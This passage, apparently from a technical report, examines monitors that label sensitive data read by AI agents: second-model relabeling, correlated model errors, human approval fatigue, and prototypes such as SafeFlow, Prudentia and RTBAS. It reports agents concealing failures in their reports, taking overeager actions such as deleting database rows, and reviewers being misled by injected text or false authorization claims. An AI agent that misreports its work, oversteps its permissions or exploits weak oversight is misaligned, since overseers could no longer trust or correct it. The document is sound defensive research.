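On data exfiltration, these rates are close to those assumed for the second labeler, which removed 95% of false labels and 5% of true ones. On the overeager actions, the second stage wrongly cleared about twice that 5%. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. But misses roughly tripled on the much larger synthetic set too, so the direction of the effect is clear.

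In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A model that reviews labels could make a similar mistake by treating a manager's approval of one report as permission to release everything the agent had read. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Scoped releases address the problem differently, by requiring each approval to specify the data and the recipient.

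The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't influence the classifier into a wrong decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an outsider's instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

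This resembles relabeling but isn't the same, because the classifier judges actions and doesn't label data. It doesn't receive file contents, so it couldn't distinguish the secretary's handbook from the salary list unless the file name or the user's request helped. The second stage adds reasoning, but no new information or stronger model. An error also does less harm than a sticky label, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task after one blocked action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

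The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks is also per call, so a run with 25 calls and independent errors would have a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong block. In the test by Sistla and colleagues, auto mode blocked a similar share of harmless runs, 9.7%, although their runs and software version were different.

More relevant information did help the classifier later. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks on recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave it facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private, and explicit rules for handling data. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had kept hidden from Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2%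 of those the earlier version had caught. A second labeler could use similar facts, for example that the utility has already published the handbook.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Relabeling with a second model is most useful if that model gets different cases wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random picks. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

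These percentages don't carry over directly to labels. A label that is either "sensitive" or "harmless" can be wrong in only one way, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The relevant figure is how often they are wrong about the same file. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

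*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of models that judged the same true or false statements. Among 15 open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.25 for text answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

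Even the lower figure would make relabeling much less useful. In the earlier calculation, a second labeler with independent errors upheld 5% of the false labels and left 2.5% of runs stuck. With a correlation of 0.25, it upholds 59% of the false labels, and 25.7% of runs stay stuck. These estimates are rough, because a correlation measured on harder questions may not hold for errors this rare. They should also be lower when the first labeler only matches file names, because the word "secretary" shouldn't particularly mislead a model that reads the handbook.

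With a single second labeler, shared errors mainly leave more false labels in place. They become a safety problem when the designer relies on several models to agree before clearing a label. Suppose two reviewing models each clear 5% of true labels and uphold 5% of false ones, and the monitor clears a label only if both want to. With 0.5% of reads sensitive, as before, the results depend heavily on the correlation:

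| Who decides | True labels cleared | Clearing pays if a leak costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| one model, 5% errors | 5% | 40 blocked tasks |
| two such models, independent errors | 0.25% | about 760 blocked tasks |
| two such models, correlation 0.25 | 1.4% | about 130 blocked tasks |
| two such models, correlation 0.39 | 2.1% | about 90 blocked tasks |
| one model, 1% errors | 1% | about 210 blocked tasks |

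Two models are still better than one of the same quality, but by far less than if their errors were independent. A single model with a 1% error rate beats both of the correlated pairs. The formula also shows why a more accurate reviewer helps so reliably, since the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong.

Choosing a second model from another company does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than whether the models were related.

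Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation φ, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

so nine judges with φ = 0.391 are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. Today's leading models are more accurate than these judges, but since more accurate models also tend to have more similar errors, their panels may not be much more independent.

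Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. When every model gets a case wrong, neither voting nor passing hard cases to a stronger model in the group can produce the right answer. An organization that wants several models to agree before it clears a label should therefore test them together on files it knows to be sensitive and count the files that every model would release.

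Disagreement between models is still useful if the monitor keeps the label whenever any model objects to clearing it. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, so the vote sometimes overruled a model that was right. Keeping the label after a single objection catches a sensitive file that most of the models would have cleared, but one mistaken objection also keeps a false label in place.

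Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. For a label, the two statements could be "this file is sensitive" and "this file is safe to publish". The test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. It can't catch a model that consistently calls a salary list harmless, so a reviewer still has to check some of the cleared files.

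### Whether a model may clear a label

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model approve actions on its own, mainly because people who are interrupted too often by a monitor stop checking an agent's actions carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Users had switched off the restrictions, written rules that allowed any command beginning with "python", or approved commands they didn't understand. OpenAI replaced the user's approval with a separate agent that reviews only actions that would leave Codex's restricted environment, or sandbox. Anthropic gives similar reasons and reports that its classifier caught more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

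In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognizing risks and working out what the user wanted, which supports using a stronger model for the second opinion. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that they don't expect this kind of system to offer deterministic guarantees.

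*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It protects groups of agents that pass work to one another. Language models help attach labels and gather evidence, but their explanations "cannot clear a taint". SafeFlow holds back every irreversible action, such as an email to an outside address, until a fixed rule has checked the whole workflow. The rule releases the action only if the task requires it, its target is authorized and it matches no forbidden pattern, such as protected data reaching an outside recipient. If two sources of labels disagree, SafeFlow keeps all the labels from both.

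This division is meant to reduce the damage a misled model can do. Dai and colleagues planted misleading text, including false claims of authorization, in the material that SafeFlow's own model reads. The share of successful attacks rose from 12.7% to at most 15.4%. The fixed rule also gives the same answer for the same labels and evidence, which makes its decisions easier to audit.

But the model's mistakes can still affect the outcome in SafeFlow. If the model fails to label a sensitive file, the rule doesn't apply, a failure that Dai and colleagues list. False labels are a problem too. SafeFlow wrongly stopped between 4.6% and 7.2% of harmless tasks on the four benchmarks, compared with 0.8% to 2.2% for the same agents without a defense. Some of these blocks occurred because a word in the request triggered a credential label and nobody had recorded that the recipient was authorized. Better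 authorization records would prevent some of them, but under the rule as written, the water report would stay blocked even if the model correctly explained that the handbook was harmless, because the file still counts as protected and the newspaper is outside the utility.

The choice doesn't have to be the same for all data. Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies" that the classifier may not approve, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Similarly, a monitor could let a model clear labels on ordinary office files but require a person to clear them on payroll or medical records.

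If a person has to confirm every clearance, the second model can still sort the cases. In the example with 8,000 runs, it would leave 2,004 labels in place and recommend clearing 3,876. The reviewer would see about 40 harmless files for every sensitive one, and would have to notice the sensitive file after approving many harmless ones.

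## Human studies: approval by a person

When the monitor blocks an email because of a label, it can prompt a person either to correct the label or to declassify the email's contents. A single "approve" button doesn't record which one the person meant.

### Two questions behind one button

A monitor should distinguish approvals that correct a false label from approvals that permit a single release. If it treats every approval as a correction, a manager who only wanted to send an auditor one figure from the salary list clears the whole list for every recipient. If every approval is a one-time release, the handbook keeps its false label, and next quarter's report triggers the same prompt. Refusals are ambiguous too. A reviewer may reject the email because a figure in it is wrong, and the monitor shouldn't treat that as confirmation that the handbook is sensitive. After interviewing 18 software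 practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar distinction in *Let the Agent Do It?*, between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

| | Correction | Declassification |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this version of the file sensitive? | May this message go to this recipient, although it may draw on a sensitive file? |
| Who can answer | someone who knows the file | someone with authority over the data |
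| What the prompt must show | the file itself, its version and the labeler's reason for marking it | the exact message and attachments, the recipient, and the sensitive files behind them |
| Effect of a yes | the monitor changes the label on that version | the monitor lets this message through and keeps the label |
| Cost of a wrong yes | any later run can leak the file | this message leaks |

For the water report, a good prompt would state that the agent wants to email `report.pdf` to the newspaper, that it read the handbook at step 4, and that the labeler marked the handbook because its name contains "secret". Most reviewers would spot the mistake from that last fact alone, and opening the file would confirm it.

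*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

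*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, suggests that approval prompts show the data's security labels and origin, since an attacker can't alter the labels. It leaves the design of such prompts to future work. There is some indirect evidence that concrete material helps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, less often approved four kinds of risky action, including reading secrets, without close review. But this is a correlation, and careful developers may both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely.

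The order of information in the prompt may also matter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on anchoring bias, people's tendency to agree more with a system's decision when they see it before making their own judgment. If a second model recommends clearing the handbook's label, the prompt should therefore show that recommendation only after the reviewer has looked at the file and answered.

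### Anthropic's test with planted commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

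| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89.0%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same.

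How much a person adds depends on whether their answer can block a command or lift a block. If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. When a person reviews a sensitivity label, the monitor has already blocked the message, and a "yes" lifts the block. If the testers could have lifted the classifier's 937 blocks and had given the same answers, only 137 would have remained. They might have done better with a prompt explaining that the classifier had objected and why, but Anthropic didn't test that.

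The test may understate or overstate how well people catch bad requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. But they knew they were under evaluation, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than one salary list among forty office files. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test, and any classifier can stop more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall.

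Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, these problems could not account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points. The exact figure of 13.6% is much less reliable as an estimate for, say, a payroll officer who reviews a few labels a week on files she knows.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. In 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic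 still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, though it notes that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Telling these explanations apart would require an estimate of how many prompts people should have refused.

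In the earlier example of 8,000 runs, 3,980 of the 5,880 labels were false, so a perfect reviewer who saw every label would clear 68% of them. A reviewer who cleared 97% would have to wrongly clear at least 1,724 of the 1,900 true labels, so we could tell from her clearance rate alone that she was failing.

If a reviewer saw only the 3,876 labels that the second model recommends clearing, 95 of which are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 97.5% of the recommendations. A reviewer who approved 97% would refuse about 116, which could include all 95 correct labels or none of them. A reviewer who performed at the testers' average rate would stop about 13 of the 95 from being cleared, and one who performed at their rate after 50 prompts would stop about five.

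Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The plan rejections show that users are willing to refuse, but most reasons for rejecting a plan, such as disliking the design, have nothing to do with safety.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

Salerno and colleagues review earlier research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention. In their own survey, 47.7% of the people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey answers are self-reported, so people may well be less careful than they said.

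In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) observed behavior directly and independently of any company selling an agent. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
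|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval also rose most among those whose comments fell most. Another explanation is that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, but this only rules out reviewers becoming more lenient about all code. Stronger evidence against improved code is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered. However, experience and date are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time.

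Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think requests were waiting in longer queues, not getting more attention. If a monitor logs only the time between a prompt and an answer, waiting time can't be separated from review time. It would also need to record when the reviewer opened the file.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agent actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who checked most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approvals. Of these, 61% often approved some actions without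 close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were most careful about requests to read secrets, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about requests to access the internet and other outside services, which 36% often approved this way. A rule of "after a sensitive read, no external send" would require approval for external access, the type of request developers reviewed least carefully.

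### Counting the reviews

If people have limited attention, a monitor should ask less often. Kolluri and colleagues propose two ways to measure how much an agent relies on approvals. Let v be the number of tool calls in a run that the monitor can't allow without a person. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes. The *task completion rate at k*, or TCR@k, is

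TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent completes three of four tasks, and these need 0, 1 and 4 approvals. Its load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its TCR@4 is 75%. TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent can complete with nobody available to answer. It shows how misleading it is to compare a monitored agent that is never allowed to ask with an unmonitored one that in practice relies on a person's approvals.

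Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action. A second version tracks labels and asks only when an action would break the policy. Fides, by Costa and colleagues, also keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the text in a variable, and the model can pass the variable's name to a tool or to an isolated second model without reading the contents. If the model opens the variable, its context becomes tainted and later actions need approval.

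Fides doesn't show the model which actions the policy restricts, so the model may open text it doesn't need. Prudentia, the new agent, gives the model the rule for each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. The model can then avoid the taint, or postpone it until no restricted action remains.

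| Agent | GPT-4o: load | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: completed with any number of approvals | GPT-5: load | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: completed with any number of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with labels | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| Fides | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

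With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as Fides and completed slightly more tasks. With GPT-4o, it needed three times as many as Fides and completed fewer tasks without help. Kolluri and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering handled the extra planning better. The load measure excludes failed tasks, so Fides's figure with GPT-4o is low partly because it completed fewer tasks than the basic agent.

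On WASP, a set of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged between 1.0 and 3.7 per task. The tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

In these experiments the variables hid untrusted text, not sensitive text, and none of the labels was false. The same planning could still help with a false sensitivity label. If the water utility's agent could predict that opening the handbook would block its email, it might take the layout from last quarter's published report instead. But if the task required the handbook, someone would have to correct the label.

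If an email lists ten tasks, Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues considered an equivalent for secrecy, in which the user would declassify a piece of data for the rest of the run. They chose approval of each call instead, because whether private data may be sent out depends heavily on the situation. Correcting a false label doesn't have this problem. The handbook is harmless whoever receives it, so one answer can safely cover many later messages.

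Every question counts equally toward the load. A request to endorse an email with ten instructions counts as one question, although the user has to judge all ten instructions and one careless answer affects ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues also counted only how often the agent would have asked. They assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop injected ones, which Anthropic's testers were far from doing reliably.

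### Fewer prompts and better answers

Asking people for fewer approvals would have a second benefit if they then answered the remaining requests more carefully. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

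| Who decides | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| a model, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| the person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People didn't give better answers when they saw fewer prompts. In the group with the model, seven of every ten prompts deserved a refusal, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, yet people approved slightly more of them. Having a second model remove the easy cases therefore won't necessarily make the reviewer more alert, even though it raises the share of real problems.

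People who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. No task required private data, so a "never" rule for such data would have blocked only excessive actions, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Some people said before the task that the assistant should never do certain things, then approved 24 of its 56 requests to do them. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never", because it leaves the decision open. An organization that never wants payroll data to leave through an agent should therefore forbid it outright.

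Yan's participants faced no real consequences. The experiment also compared whole designs, so it can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, and eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. The participants who had to approve every action by hand blocked 59.6% of excessive actions, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw short plain-language descriptions with the amount, recipient or data involved, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. That may explain part of the gap, but the people, tasks and risks differed too.

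*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the limit on attention as an inverted U, with the best results at a moderate workload. The curve is simulated, and no study with real reviewers has established where it peaks. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either.

### Reliance on the agent's account

A tired reviewer is likely to read the agent's explanation instead of the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports and don't always give the real reasons for their actions. If the water utility's agent had read both the handbook and the salary list, its summary might mention only the handbook, and a reviewer who relied on it would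 approve a release without knowing about the salaries.

According to *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, a natural-language summary is the most common way to explain what an agent did, and users can verify it only by going back to the run. Links to the pages the agent visited don't fully solve this, because a page may have changed since the agent saw it. A prompt asking a person to clear a label therefore needs to show the stored version of what the agent read and take its list of files from the monitor's own log.

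In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people looked for errors in agents' runs using a redesigned view of each run. They found errors faster than with the ordinary view, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. Both effects are uncertain with only 12 people. If the second is real, a clear and complete approval prompt could make a mistaken clearance harder to reverse, because the reviewer would feel sure of it.

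A program could also search the run for things the agent left out of its account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such programs, which must find consequential choices the agent didn't show the user and cite the supporting evidence. For a label review, the program could list every sensitive file that contributed to a message, so that a reviewer who clears the handbook also learns about the salary list.

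### Approvals wider than the question

People who are tired of permission prompts often give the agent much broader permission than it needs. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allow certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% of active users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Eighty of the reports of damaged files involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically.

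The equivalent for labels is a reviewer who answers a question about the handbook with "don't ask again about files from the secretary's office". That answer clears both the handbook and the salary list next to it. A monitor that learns from past answers could create the same rule without anyone asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

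Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is active, so the commands still go through its classifier. ConLeash, a design from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), is more selective. It reuses an approval only for the same tool and within stated limits on its inputs. Sixteen people rated it against a baseline, but ratings from such a small group can't show whether it prevents wrong releases.

Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people examine plans more critically than single steps. But someone who approves "write the water report and email it to the newspaper" hasn't seen the report and doesn't know which files the agent will open. Approving the plan can replace routine questions, but it can't settle whether a label that appears later is false.

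### Planted test cases

The only direct way to test whether a reviewer catches sensitive files is to show her some whose status is already known. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from a group that includes a former US bank regulator, proposes this kind of test for banks. The system occasionally inserts a wrong but harmless action among the agent's real requests, intercepts it if the reviewer approves it, and records the result. The draft would combine these results with how long reviewers take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. Under the proposal, if the records show that reviewers approve by reflex, the bank may no longer describe the agent as one whose every important action a person approves, even if the agent's settings require that approval.

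A test of label reviews could use an invented salary list with an ordinary file name, marked sensitive and sent to the reviewer like any other file. If she clears it, the monitor keeps the label and notifies her. No real data is at risk. The test should use the same prompt and kind of workload as real reviews, since Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session than at the start.

A few tests can reveal a very poor reviewer, but they aren't enough to certify a good one. Someone who catches 13.6% of sensitive files has about a 48% chance of missing all of the first five. A reviewer would have to catch 59 test files in a row to show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 95% of sensitive files. A small office could take years to give her that many tests without overloading her, although it could pool several reviewers' results to estimate their average.

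Hsu and colleagues don't report a trial of their proposal, so it is unclear whether planted cases also make people more careful. They might, because a reviewer who finds something wrong now and then has a reason to keep looking. Yan's results give some reason for doubt. People whose prompts were mostly about excessive actions still approved nearly half of those actions, although nobody told them afterwards which answers had been wrong.

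## Prototype systems: releases limited by time, recipient and content

The main objection to a time window is that waiting doesn't remove the data. Suppose the water utility's agent opens the real salary list, writes a page of notes about it and saves one line to its long-term memory. When the window ends, the agent still has the list in its context, the notes on disk and the line in memory, but the monitor treats the agent as if it had never read the list.

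Some prototypes remove sensitive data, hide it, or keep labels on stored copies. Others limit each release by recipient and content, and use time limits only to end a permission.

### When a time window is sound

Call anything that a sensitive source has influenced a *remnant* of it, and count the source itself as one. The remnants of the salary list include its text in the context, the notes, the saved line, and any decision the agent made because of a salary. A window that ends at time t is sound for a source s if, at time t,

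every remnant of s is gone or still carries the label of s

This is enough because information from the list can only reach a message sent after t through a chain of remnants, at least one of which existed at time t. That remnant still had its label, and the monitor passes labels on at every later step, so the message has the label too and the monitor blocks it. But if even one remnant has lost its label, the agent can copy it into an email and the monitor will let it through.

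The condition doesn't depend on the length of the window, so a context that the system deletes after ten steps can meet it, and notes that have been on disk for a year can fail it. Hunt and Sands's condition for erasure is similar, but this one allows copies to survive if they keep their labels. A false label could expire at any time without harm, but the monitor can't distinguish false labels from true ones, so the system has to meet the condition for all of them.

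### A fresh context for each task

In *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (2005), Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues dealt with the same problem in web servers that handle many people's private data. Each process (a running program) in their experimental operating system has two labels. Its send label records what data has reached it, much like an agent's taint, and its receive label sets the most restricted data it may accept. Leaving aside special privileges, process P may send a message to process Q only if

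send label of P ⊑ receive label of Q

where ⊑ means "is no stricter than". When the message arrives, Q's send label becomes the join of the two send labels.

Under this rule, an ordinary web server that has handled requests from both Ann and Ben can't answer either of them, because its send label now covers both users and neither connection accepts the other user's data. Giving the server the right to remove labels would solve this, but then one flaw in the server could expose every user's data. Running a separate copy for each user would be safe but would burden the machine with thousands of processes.

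Asbestos instead uses *event processes*, small isolated contexts inside a single server process. The server handles each request in the user's own context, creating one if needed. That context holds only that user's data and labels, so Ann's context never picks up Ben's label. This isolation used about 1.5 memory pages per user, roughly 6 kilobytes. The label checks slowed the server, but Efstathopoulos and colleagues found it competitive in some ways with Apache, a standard web server, while it stored data for thousands of users.

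The equivalent for an agent is a new conversation for each task, much like the `clear` operation in LLMbda. The utility's agent could answer a payroll question, then email an unrelated report in a new conversation, without anyone having to judge whether a label was true. But a new conversation wouldn't help with the falsely labeled handbook, because the agent needs it for the water report and would pick up the same label when it read the file again.

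This approach also depends on separating the contexts correctly. In Asbestos, a trusted program assigns connections to users, and a mistake could put one user's data in another's context. An agent system has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If it carries an unlabeled summary of the old conversation into the new one, the window is no longer sound.

When a label check fails, Asbestos drops the message but may still report success to the sender, because programs could otherwise use the pattern of delivered and dropped messages to leak secrets. An agent monitor can hardly do the same, since the user needs to know when an email wasn't sent.

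### Masking the history before each call

A system can also keep the conversation but hide parts of it from the model, as Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *RTBAS*. Before each tool call, their system goes through these steps:

1. A screener selects the parts of the history that the next action depends on.
2. The system joins the labels of those parts.
3. It masks every part whose own label doesn't fit within the joined label.
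4. The model proposes a tool call based on what remains.
5. The system checks the joined label against the tool's policy, and asks the user if the policy doesn't allow the call.

The call's result also gets the joined label. If the screener misses the salary list, the joined label stays Public and step 3 hides the list, so the model can't put it in an email. If the screener wrongly selects the list, the label rises and the user gets an unnecessary question. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes can make the agent less useful but can't compromise security.

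That conclusion does not hold completely, because the screener reads the unmasked history, so its choice of what to hide can depend on a secret and reveal a little about it. The scheme also works poorly with only two labels. When the agent needs the handbook, the joined label becomes Sensitive, so the salary list, which is also Sensitive, stays visible. With labels that identify their sources, the system could show the handbook and hide the list.

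Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is another language model that reads the history and names the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input. In an offline test, the network was right 81% of the time.

On AgentDojo, where the labels recorded trust, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. It missed one possible injection because the text was treated as the user's own and labeled trusted. Under attack, the share of tasks completed fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The test skipped every suspicious call instead of asking a user, so some of the failed tasks might have succeeded with approval.

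To test secrecy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks for simulated payment, flight-booking and shopping assistants. Each task started with an earlier conversation that could already contain private data, which is close to the situation a time window is meant for. They decided by hand which calls needed the user's confirmation.

| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary question | Tasks with a necessary question missing |
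|---|---|---|
| mask all private data, never ask | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| ask before every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

The paper's formal definitions of the two error rates appear to be swapped, so these counts follow its discussion of the results. A missing question doesn't necessarily mean a leak. For example, when the system masks all private data, it may try to book a flight without the card number it needs. The sample is also small, so 4 of 37 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 25%.

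On the banking tasks, masking with the language-model screener roughly doubled the average price of a run, from 1.5 to 3.2 cents, and the time, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

Masking covers only the conversation, so data can still lose its label in a tool. Zhong and colleagues describe one messaging tool that may handle private data and another that returns sent messages labeled as public. If the agent sends the user a private note and then reads the sent messages, the note comes back without its label. They therefore require every tool to follow the same policy, so a tool that stores data must also store its label.
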